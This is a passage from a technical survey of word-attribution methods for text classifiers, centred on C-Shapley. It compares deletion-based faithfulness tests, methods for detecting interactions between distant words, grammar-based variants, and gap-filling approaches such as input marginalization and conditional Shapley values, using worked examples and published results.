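If the test removes one word, the Shapley ranking does worse than leave-one-out. Its top word is "awful" or "terrible", and removing either leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there. Leave-one-out ranks "dull" first, and removing it lowers the score by 0.4. If the test removes two words, the Shapley ranking does better, because removing both "awful" and "terrible" lowers the score by 1.0, compared with only 0.4 for leave-one-out.

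So which method scores best can depend on how many words the test removes. Hanjie Chen and colleagues also found that leave-one-out beat HEDGE when they removed only a small share of the words. When a test deletes exactly one word, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it picks the word whose deletion lowers confidence the most.

Scores are also hard to compare across models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models of four features, for which the correct attributions are known. One model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the features in the correct order and averaging the drop over all four steps gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model relies on fewer features.

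The highest possible score varies just as much in real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. C-Shapley's drop from 0.629 on the IMDB LSTM to 0.331 on BERT therefore does not show that it explains BERT worse.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by searching for the word orders that give the lowest and highest AOPC, then rescaling:

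normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The correction often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. It changed the ranking of methods within a model much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 between the old and new scores. This problem therefore probably doesn't undermine the comparisons of C-Shapley with other methods within each model.

The search also shows that a program can win a deletion test without attributions. By trying many orders for removing words, it will find one that lowers the model's confidence faster than any general scoring rule. For someone who only wants to know which words to remove to change a prediction, the search is a better tool than C-Shapley, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Keeping the five best partial orders at each step was enough for most data sets, but the AG News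 model needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues speculate that some words in those texts have an effect only when the program removes them together.

### Repairing the test

Removing the highest-scored 20% of words usually leaves a text full of gaps. Deletion tests therefore judge C-Shapley by how the model responds to the kind of unnatural input the method is meant to avoid.

One of the first fixes was ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which also removes the top-scored words from the training texts and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model still classifies well, the removed words were not essential. As Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity*, ROAR requires a new model for every explanation method, and the pattern of blanks can reveal the answer. For example, if a method mostly blanks out the ends of negative reviews, the new model can learn that a blank at the end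 means "negative". *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a later method, ROAD, which avoids retraining by filling in the missing parts.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different fix, F-Fidelity. They train a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts removed, without using any explanation. The test then removes a random selection of the top-scored parts, never more than were removed in training. This keeps the test inputs similar to the training inputs and avoids the leak, but the test now measures the behavior of a modified copy.

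To find out which deletion test works best, they needed explanations whose quality they already knew. They took a reasonable explanation and replaced increasing amounts of it with noise, so the correct ranking ran from the least noisy version to the noisiest. A perfect test that removes the top features should give a correlation of −1 with the amount of the original explanation that remains, because better explanations leave the model with lower accuracy. (They actually report accuracy drops, but use this sign convention in their results.)

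On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the plain deletion test failed with one type of explanation. Its correlation was 0.81, which means that it tended to rank noisier versions higher. ROAR did even worse, at 0.99, while F-Fidelity did better, at −0.60. On text, the plain test already ranked the explanations almost perfectly for LSTMs on SST-2 and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

This result supports deletion tests on text, but only in an easy case. Detecting that a fifth of an explanation is noise is much easier than distinguishing L-Shapley from C-Shapley. All the versions also came from the same original explanation, so the experiment could not detect the bias toward similar methods that Ju and colleagues found.

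Some newer tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in these "soft" tests. In the version that keeps important words, each word's score is its chance of staying. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, the test keeps three times as many words for the first method, which may do better only because of this. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average score, then repeat the test for different averages.

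They applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral models. Their attribution method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. The tests still replace whole words with zeros, so they leave gaps in the text even when the words are chosen at random.

### What people can read from the top words

Jianbo Chen and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, in a study they added to the version of their paper presented at ICLR in 2019. They used 200 movie reviews, with five annotators per review. Some annotators saw only the ten top-scored words, and others saw the review with its top words masked. The table shows how often their judgments agreed with the review's true label.

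| Method | Top ten words shown | Top words masked |
|---|---|---|
| C-Shapley | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| L-Shapley | 0.97 | 0.615 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The differences in the first column are small. C-Shapley and L-Shapley are four reviews apart out of 200. The differences in the second column are much larger, and C-Shapley did worst at hiding the sentiment. People could still tell the sentiment of most reviews after C-Shapley's top words were masked.

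C-Shapley's highest-scored words may form readable phrases but leave out other important words. In a regression on spans of up to four words, a word in the middle of a text appears in ten spans, six of which also include the next word. Neighboring words may therefore get similar scores, and "or" may rank highly because it follows "heartwarming". A list of ten words that includes whole phrases is easy to understand, but it leaves fewer places for sentiment words from elsewhere in the review.

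Neither column shows what the model used. For example, a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" would list those words, but nobody could guess from them whether a post was about Christianity or atheism. An unfaithful explanation that listed "God" and "church" would do much better with human judges.

To test how far a model's reasoning can differ from a person's, Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64% of the time. A person would need the question, so an explanation that assigned the question little importance might accurately describe the model even if it looked wrong to a human judge.

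Hanjie Chen and colleagues asked people to guess the model's prediction instead of the true label, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation. Nine annotators saw the top-scored words or phrases from 100 IMDB reviews and could also say they were unable to guess. For the LSTM, the share of correct guesses was 0.89 with HEDGE, 0.85 with LIME, 0.82 with leave-one-out, 0.78 with permutation sampling, 0.75 with L-Shapley, 0.73 with C-Shapley and 0.56 with KernelSHAP. C-Shapley did slightly worse than L-Shapley here, after doing slightly better in the earlier human study.

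Explanations still score better in this version of the study if they match human expectations. With HEDGE's explanations, people correctly guessed the LSTM's predictions more often than BERT's (0.89 against 0.75), even though BERT was the more accurate classifier. Hanjie Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. Another possibility is that HEDGE explains BERT poorly, or that it correctly identifies cues that BERT uses but people would not.

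## What is lost when distant words act together?

Suppose a program checks delivery notes for contradictions and flags this one: "The parcel left London on Tuesday and reached our office on Monday." Neither day is suspicious without the other. Here v is 1 if the text contains both "Tuesday" and "Monday", and 0 otherwise.

The exact Shapley value of each day is 1/2, because whichever day is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. But the days are six positions apart, so if k is 5 or less, C-Shapley never runs the model on a text that contains both. Every output it compares is 0, and every word scores zero. The regression on spans of up to four words gives the same result.

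A larger k helps only partly. With the corrected weights, C-Shapley gives "Tuesday" credit only when the six words after it, up to and including "Monday", are all added before it. This happens in one-seventh of random orderings, so "Tuesday" scores 1/7. Its Myerson value is also 1/7, as is the Myerson value of each of the five words in between. Those five words don't affect the model's output, but they get credit because the two days would fall into separate groups without them.

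| Method | "Tuesday" | "Monday" | Each word in between | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| C-Shapley, k up to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-Shapley, k of 6 or more, corrected weights | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 2/7 |
| Myerson value | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1 |

L-Shapley gives the exact answer at k = 6, but in a long text this takes 4,096 model runs per word, compared with 49 for C-Shapley. The error bound for C-Shapley does not apply here, because its independence conditions exclude pairs like this one.

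### Why attention makes this more likely

The small convolutional network in the original movie review experiment has a three-word window, so it never compares distant words directly. Distant words can still affect each other's contributions because later layers combine the window's outputs. But those layers receive only the strongest outputs, which limits how precisely they can relate distant words.

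BERT and most current language models are transformers. Their attention mechanism lets a position draw information directly from distant positions, so a single layer can relate "Tuesday" to "Monday" as easily as to the word next to it. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on earlier ones. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* that explanations restricted to neighboring words are therefore inconsistent with how these models work. However, the architecture only makes distant interactions possible, and experiments are needed to show whether a trained model relies on them.

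### The same method with and without the rule

Ju and colleagues tested this on explanations that group words into a hierarchy. Earlier methods of this type, including HEDGE, allow only groups of adjacent words, a restriction that Ju and colleagues call the "connecting rule". Their method starts with each word as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most strongly, wherever they are in the text.

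To measure an interaction, the program scores each group with an existing attribution method, such as leave-one-out or LIME. It then checks how much the score of one group changes when the other is missing:

interaction(g, h) = |score of g − score of g without h| + |score of h − score of h without g|

In the delivery note, "Monday" and "Tuesday" each have a leave-one-out score of 1, which falls to 0 if the other day is missing. The pair therefore has an interaction of 2, while every other pair has 0, so the program merges the two days first. Under the connecting rule, they could join only as part of a group of at least seven words.

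Their main example comes from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. One sentence describes a buffet as "available" and the other contains "has a buffet". The model correctly predicts entailment, and the explanation combines "has a" with "available". Under the connecting rule, these words would be grouped only near the top of the hierarchy, in a group too large to show which words matter. Sentiment can also depend on distant words. In "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", the important words are "courage" and "is inspiring", but "courage" is seven positions before "is".

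The published version, *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the method with several others on BERT. The table gives AOPC after removing the top 20% of words (higher is better). The last column also includes results for the top 10%.

| Method | SST-2, padded | SST-2, deleted | MNLI, padded | MNLI, deleted | Average of all tests |
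|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.658 | 0.682 | 0.525 |
| L-Shapley | 0.410 | 0.456 | 0.674 | 0.718 | 0.535 |
| HEDGE | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.547 |
| LIME | 0.566 | 0.558 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.625 |
| New method with leave-one-out | 0.590 | 0.563 | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.636 |
| New method with LIME | 0.624 | 0.619 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.685 |

These results alone do not show that the connecting rule is harmful, because the methods differ in many other ways. An ablation, which changes one part of a method and keeps the rest, gives better evidence. Ju and colleagues reran the leave-one-out version but allowed it to merge only adjacent groups. It did worse than the unrestricted version on both SST-2 and MNLI, at every share of removed words they tried. They show this in graphs and don't give the size of the difference.

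The restricted version still did much better than plain leave-one-out and better than merging groups at random, so a good deal of what the method finds is in contiguous phrases.

Some of the unrestricted version's advantage may come from its wider search. For the first merge in a 23-word sentence, it can choose from 253 pairs, while the restricted version can choose from only 22. Because leave-one-out resembles the deletion test, a wider search should find more damaging removals. But the additional pairs would help little if distant words never interacted.

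The experiment also tests ways of grouping words, not C-Shapley itself. The program measures a group's importance by removing it from the full text, whereas C-Shapley runs the model on short spans. The ablation shows that requiring groups to be contiguous makes explanations of BERT worse, but it doesn't measure how much this requirement affects C-Shapley.

Later work has also dropped the contiguity rule. In *PE*, Qian Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", where "Even" changes the effect of "sorrow" from four positions away. Their method builds hierarchies six times faster than the LIME version of Ju and colleagues' method. On short movie reviews, it beat the leave-one-out version by 0.235 in AOPC. Their ablations varied other parts of the method, so they did not test contiguity again.

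### What interactions look like in language models

A Shapley score of 1/2 for each day would not show that the days act as a pair, because two words that each added 1/2 independently would get the same scores. Some newer methods therefore report interactions directly.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. Removing a word flips the sign of every term whose set contains it. The 12-word delivery note has 4,096 possible terms, but only four are nonzero: a constant, one for each day and one for the pair, each equal to 1/4. The terms add up to 1 when both days are present and to 0 when either or both are missing.

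Such a sum is called sparse because nearly all its terms are zero. SPEX uses sparsity to avoid checking every set. It chooses which words to hide according to an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It then identifies the sets with large terms from the pattern of changes in the model's output. A simple formula converts the terms into Shapley values without further model runs. For the delivery note, it gives the correct value of 1/2 for each day.

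To test the result, Kang and colleagues hid random words in 10,000 ways per text and calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the fitted terms explained. They used LIME, which gives each word a single score, as the comparison.

| Task | Length of text | R² with LIME | R² with SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.97 | 209 |
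| Movie reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

The movie review model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other two tasks, DROP and HotpotQA, used a Llama model with three billion parameters. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. For HotpotQA, the program hid whole sentences instead of words.

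Including interactions improves the fit, but the size of the improvement varies widely. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, single-word scores alone explain 62% of the variation, and adding interactions raises this to 76%. The remaining 24% may include many weaker interactions that SPEX missed.

Most of the interactions involved fewer than five words, partly because Kang and colleagues set up the code to recover sets of up to about five.

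*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. When a set of words had a large interaction term, on average over 80% of the sets with one word fewer also had one. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so the method trains them to imitate the model and then extracts the terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough for sentiment classification and for matching images with captions.

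C-Shapley can miss two distant words that interact, even when each also has a large term of its own. In the delivery note, the pair term comes with a term for each day, as Butler and colleagues describe, but "Tuesday" still adds nothing in any short span. This is because a single-word term reflects the word's average effect over all subsets of the text, including those that contain "Monday".

The most important question for C-Shapley is how far apart the interacting words are, but neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX reports statistics on this. The words are close together in some examples and far apart in others. Kang and colleagues introduce their method with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where the interacting words "never" and "fails" are adjacent. C-Shapley would include that pair even at k = 1.

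A much longer interaction appeared when Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma. The trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it toward the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The shortest span that contains all four words has at least 33 words. A Llama model also failed the puzzle, but one of its main interactions was among three consecutive words, "you haven't yet".

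In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. A short span of words could not connect sentences like these.

There are two reasons to be cautious about using these results against C-Shapley. SPEX hides about half of a text at random, so some of the interactions may arise only in the kind of broken text that C-Shapley is designed to avoid. SPEX also needs many more model runs, with 35,328 for a 326-word review at the setting in the table, whereas the span regression in the original experiments used about 1,300. ProxySPEX would need between roughly 5,400 and 21,800, depending on the setting.

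### Letting grammar decide which words are connected

C-Shapley treats a text as a line of words, but its definition works for any graph. If the graph linked words by grammar instead of adjacency, a span limit might no longer separate words that belong together.

In a dependency tree, each word is attached to the word it depends on, and the main verb is usually at the top. In the sentence about the band, "courage" is the subject of "is", so the two words are neighbors in the tree though they are seven positions apart in the text. The tree helps much less with the delivery note, where the path from "Tuesday" to "Monday" runs through "on", "left", "reached" and the second "on", so it contains six words instead of seven. Using the tree would raise each day's Myerson value only from 1/7 to 1/6.

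Two published methods use grammar, but neither simply runs C-Shapley on such a tree. The first is by two of the four researchers who proposed C-Shapley. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use a constituency tree, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. They run the model once on each phrase, with padding in place of the other words, and then choose the word scores ψ that minimize

the sum, over all phrases S in the tree, of [v(S) − the sum of ψ(i) over the words i in S]²

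This takes fewer than two model runs per word. Chen and Jordan prove that the scores extend the Banzhaf value, which is like the Shapley value but gives every coalition the same weight.

The phrases in the tree are still contiguous spans, but they are all grammatical and some are long. In the running movie review example, one phrase joins "is", "not" and "heartwarming or entertaining", so "not" and "entertaining" appear in the same query.

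Long phrases do not guarantee sensible word scores. In the delivery note, only the whole sentence and the part from "left" to "Monday" contain both days. Solving the equation for a standard parse gives scores of about 0.03 each for "Tuesday" and "Monday" and about 0.33 for "and". The days score lower because they also belong to several smaller phrases that score zero, while the only such phrase containing "and" is the word itself.

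LS-Tree does better when it scores phrases instead of words. It measures a phrase's interaction by how much the fitted scores change when the phrase is added to a calculation that leaves out the larger phrases containing it. In the delivery note, this score is zero for every phrase shorter than the one from "left" to "Monday". A reader would learn that the two halves of that phrase interact, but not which words are responsible.

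Chen and Jordan also compared four models by correlating each model's word scores with the weights of a simple linear model that ignores word order. On IMDB reviews, the average correlation was 0.55 for an LSTM, 0.44 for a convolutional network and 0.32 for BERT, and BERT was also lowest on the other two data sets. This suggests that words interact more in BERT, but the measure doesn't separate nearby interactions from distant ones.

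*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020) makes a different criticism, that LS-Tree can't discover how the model itself groups words because it takes its structure from a parser. The paper's method instead builds the tree from interactions measured in the model.

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to explain which word a language model predicts next. A coalition contains every word above a certain level of the tree and any selection of words from that level. In "It is not heartwarming", a typical parser puts "is" at the top and the other three words below it. To score "not", the method adds it to five coalitions: the empty text, "is", "It is", "is heartwarming" and "It is heartwarming". It then takes the unweighted average of the five contributions.

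This approach does not require spans, so distant words can appear together while the words between them are missing. But a word never joins a coalition that contains words from lower levels. In the delivery note, "Monday" is one level below "Tuesday". "Tuesday" therefore scores zero, while "Monday" scores 9/49, or about 0.18. The two words have identical roles in the model, but the method scores them differently because of their places in the sentence. The scores also no longer add up to the model's output, as Amara and colleagues acknowledge.

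The method was tested on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. The test keeps the top half of the words and measures how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens fall, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Mistral, Negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
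| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |

SyntaxShap did better than the other three on Mistral but worse than leave-one-out and permutation sampling on GPT-2. The Mistral results are hard to interpret because leave-one-out and permutation sampling did worse there than random scores on all three data sets. The model's response to shortened sentences, or the way the methods were applied, may have put them at a disadvantage.

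Both grammatical methods also have trouble with texts of more than one sentence. Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and leave interactions between sentences out of their experiments. Amara and colleagues work with one sentence at a time and warn that splitting a longer text may lose relations between its sentences. They also recommend their method only for fairly simple English sentences, because it depends on an accurate parser. Neither method would connect "has a" with "available" in the buffet example, because those words are in different sentences.

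### Are contiguous groups worth keeping because people can read them?

One defense of contiguity is that people read phrases more easily than scattered words, and Ju and colleagues accept this. They can't draw their explanations as ordinary trees, so they show only the newly merged group at each step. Kang and colleagues say that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues find interactions harder to understand than single-word scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX on HotpotQA only list relevant text. Agreement with such a list does not show that people can understand the combinations.

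This is a good reason to limit what an explanation displays, but a weak reason to limit which texts the model receives. C-Shapley shows the reader one score per word and none of the spans behind it, so including distant words in the queries would not make the scores harder to read.

An explanation can also show how distant words interact by linking contiguous phrases. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) asked three people to explain each of 7,071 examples from SNLI and FEVER by linking phrases in the two parts of the input. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", an annotator might link "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The linked phrases can be any distance apart. The researchers then tested six language models and found that the models relied on the interactions people had marked, especially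 those the annotators agreed on.

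## What other ways are there to avoid unnatural inputs?

C-Shapley keeps most gaps out of the model's input by ignoring distant words. Another approach fills the gaps, so that the model receives complete sentences and the distant words stay in the text. Unlike training on reduced texts, it leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Filling the gap with likely words

BERT learned language partly by predicting hidden words, so it can estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill a gap. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use these estimates to score a word in four steps:

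1. Hide the word and let BERT give every possible replacement a probability.
2. Put each replacement into the text and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by the replacements' probabilities.
4. Subtract the log odds of this average from the log odds of the original output.

Suppose a classifier gives "It is not heartwarming" a 95% probability of being negative (the numbers in this example are invented). To score "not", the program hides the word and gets four candidate replacements from BERT.

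| Replacement | BERT's probability | Classifier's probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| hardly | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| very | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| so | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.40, so losing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.55. Kim and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give a score of 4.25 − (−0.58) = 4.83.

Every input here is a normal sentence. Padding can give very different results, as an example from Kim and colleagues shows. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowered this to 89.0%, which makes the comma look important. Replacing the comma with "a" gave 97.7%, and replacing it with "not" gave 45.7%, but BERT gave "not" a low probability in that position, so this output had little weight in the average.

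*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposes nearly the same method. It draws 100 replacements per word from BERT and uses the difference in probability instead of log odds. It also gives an example of how a default answer can distort deletion scores. If a classifier labels every ungrammatical sentence negative, almost every word of "It's a masterpiece" looks important, while no word of a negative review does.

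In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", their method gave "forced" a high score, while deletion did not. BERT's replacements included "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet", which turned the prediction positive, so the score compares "forced" with other words that could stand there. Across whole data sets, the two kinds of score had correlations of 0.60 for MNLI, 0.52 for SST-2 and 0.25 for CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. Choosing between filling and deleting can therefore change the scores a lot, but these correlations don't show which is better.

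Both methods leave all the other words in place, so they can detect distant interactions. In the delivery note about "Tuesday" and "Monday", replacing "Tuesday" with "Friday" changes the output from 1 to 0. If BERT gives "Tuesday" itself a probability of 15%, the difference in probability is 0.85, whereas C-Shapley gives the word a score of zero for any k up to 5.

The number of model runs is a problem. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and Kim and colleagues skip those with a probability below 1 in 100,000. This still leaves an average of 791 runs per word, or about 258,000 for a 326-word review. Raising the threshold to 1 in 1,000 leaves 33 runs per word, and the scores correlate at 0.993 with those from the full vocabulary.

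### When BERT restores the missing word

When input marginalization hides a word, BERT can often guess it. The text then stays the same, so the classifier's output doesn't change and the word looks unimportant. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, consider this a basic flaw of the method. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 99.97%, so "hot" scores close to zero regardless of how the classifier uses it.

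If q is BERT's probability for the original word, the difference in probability is

(1 − q) × (original output − average output with the other replacements)

which cannot be larger than 1 − q. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first choice was the original word 49% of the time on movie reviews (SST), 59% on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, and 65% on MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages. In these cases its average probability for the word was 0.81 to 0.86, which limits a typical score to about 0.19.

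The limit is looser on the log-odds scale, where the score can reach 7.9 if a classifier is 99.9% confident and q is 0.81. But a word as predictable as "hot" gets a low score on either scale.

A replacement with a similar meaning has much the same effect. In the "not" example, "hardly" contributes 0.18 of the 0.40 average. Text that the classifier doesn't use can also lower a word's score. Suppose "It just sucks" follows the sentence, and the classifier ignores everything after the first period. BERT still uses the added text, and might now give "not" a probability of 80%, "hardly" 10%, and "very" and "so" 5% each. The average then rises to 0.855, and the difference in probability falls from 0.55 to 0.095.

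A better language model can make this worse. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on movie reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007. They count this as an improvement, because "film" shouldn't affect a review's sentiment. But the classifier was the same both times, so only BERT's ability to predict "film" could have changed the score.

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with leave-one-out, which simply deletes the word. The table shows results for movie reviews.

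| Test | Better result | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence as top words are deleted | Lower | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Average confidence as BERT replaces top words | Lower | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Accuracy after retraining without the top 10% of words | Lower | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Overlap with words that people marked | Higher | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| Scores that change sign when the classifier's last layer is randomized | Higher | 62% | 71% |

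The first two rows are weak evidence, because each method does best on the test that resembles it. This also weakens the original evidence for input marginalization, since Kim and colleagues relied partly on the test in the second row. In the retraining test, leave-one-out had a small advantage, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed 20% or 30% of the words. The last row is the most direct evidence for the objection. Randomizing the classifier should change its explanation, but it changed the scores from input marginalization less than those from leave-one-out.

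Overall, these results suggest that input marginalization is no better than deletion, but not much worse. The problem is probably greater in long texts, where BERT has more context for its guesses. On MultiRC, where examples average 299 tokens, input marginalization found 6% of the tokens that people had marked, compared with 29% for leave-one-out.

Excluding the original word from the replacements would not solve the problem. BERT's second most likely word for "hot" was "compressed", with a probability of 0.01%, so the remaining candidates would again produce unnatural text.

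Another explanation for the weak results is that deleting one word does little damage. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while LIME, which removes about half the words at once, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues therefore tried filling LIME's gaps with BERT's most likely words. After they removed the top 20% of words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was 72.2% with the filled version and 75.3% with ordinary LIME, so the filled version had found more useful words. However, the filled version agreed slightly less well with people's markings.

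This second experiment is more relevant to C-Shapley, because Shapley methods also remove many words at once. But BERT has less context when more words are missing, and Harbecke and Alt warn that combining their method with Shapley values could increase its error.

### Averaging over realistic texts

Input marginalization measures a word's contribution only when all the other words are present. It therefore shares leave-one-out's problem with "1 OR 1". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, avoid this by applying the same kind of averaging to every coalition in the Shapley value:

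v(S) = the average of the model's output over realistic inputs that contain S

The conditional value function averages the model's output over complete reviews that have the coalition's words in the same positions. For the coalition of "It" and "heartwarming", these are reviews with "It" as the first word and "heartwarming" as the fourth, so the model never has to process "It heartwarming". Without the condition, the same formula would insert words from unrelated reviews.

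*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every coalition, or 2^d in total. Looking up matching texts in the training data doesn't work either, because once a few words and their positions are fixed, usually only one review matches, so v already equals the score of the full text and the remaining words add nothing. In the extreme case that Sundararajan and Najmi describe, every feature value occurs only once in the data, and all features get equal credit, however the model uses them.

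Frye and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first trains a generative model to fill in the missing parts, then averages the original model's outputs over many completed inputs. The second trains a substitute model to predict, from a partly masked input, the original model's output for the complete input, by minimizing squared error. Suppose two equally common inputs look identical after masking, and the original model gives one a score of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The substitute minimizes its squared error by predicting 0.5, the conditional average.

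The substitute receives inputs with gaps, but it was trained on such inputs. The original model runs only on complete, real inputs and doesn't need retraining, so an outside auditor could use this method. The substitute was also more accurate in tests. On survey data about drug use, with ten yes/no features, its mean squared error was 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0634 for unrelated replacements. The lowest possible error was 0.0436. The substitute needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model for the same precision, but every new classifier requires a new substitute.

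In another experiment, the correct explanation was known in advance. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy copies of the same hidden bit. In 1% of the points, the first five features had the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Shapley values computed with unrelated replacements failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

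The errors occurred because mixing values from different points created new outliers. This is a good counterexample to the argument, based largely on linear models, that unnatural inputs do no harm. But the experiments used tabular data and images of handwritten digits, so they don't show how well either method would work on text.

### Credit for a word the model ignores

Conditional values can give credit to a word that has no effect, just as they can to the unused features in the diabetes model. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a two-word text ends in "Angeles" and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for "Los Angeles". Suppose also that 1% of the training texts end in "Angeles", but 90% of those that start with "Los" do.

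With nothing known, the average output is 0.01. Knowing only "Los" raises it to 0.90, and knowing only "Angeles" raises it to 1. "Los" therefore adds 0.89 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.445.

| Method | "Los" | "Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with padding | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.445 | 0.545 |
| Input marginalization (difference in probability) | 0 | 0.10 |

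Only the first row matches how the classifier works. C-Shapley with padding and the corrected weights gives the same result, because every coalition of two adjacent words is a span. Conditional values divide the credit almost equally. Input marginalization gives the important word a low score because "Los" makes that word easy to guess.

This does not break the rule that a word with no effect must score zero. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that the rule applies to the value function v, not to the model. "Los" changes v because it makes "Angeles" more likely.

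Whether this credit is a mistake depends on the purpose of the explanation, and Frye and colleagues give a case where it is useful. They trained a model to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further to ignore sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the people, so other features had presumably taken over most of the role of sex. The unconditional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would want to know that the predictions had hardly changed. But a developer looking for the inputs responsible for the predictions would be misled by credit for a column the model no longer uses.

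Because the words in a review help predict one another, conditional credit would spread across many of them. For example, a movie title that appears mainly in negative reviews could get a high score even if the classifier used only words like "sucks".

### Removing a phrase while varying its surroundings

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, fill in the words around a phrase instead of the phrase itself. They call the method sampling and occlusion. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the program replaces its neighbors with words from a language model, which might produce "The film was very boring". It runs the classifier on this sentence, then again with a blank token in place of "very", and records the difference. The score is the average difference over many such sentences:

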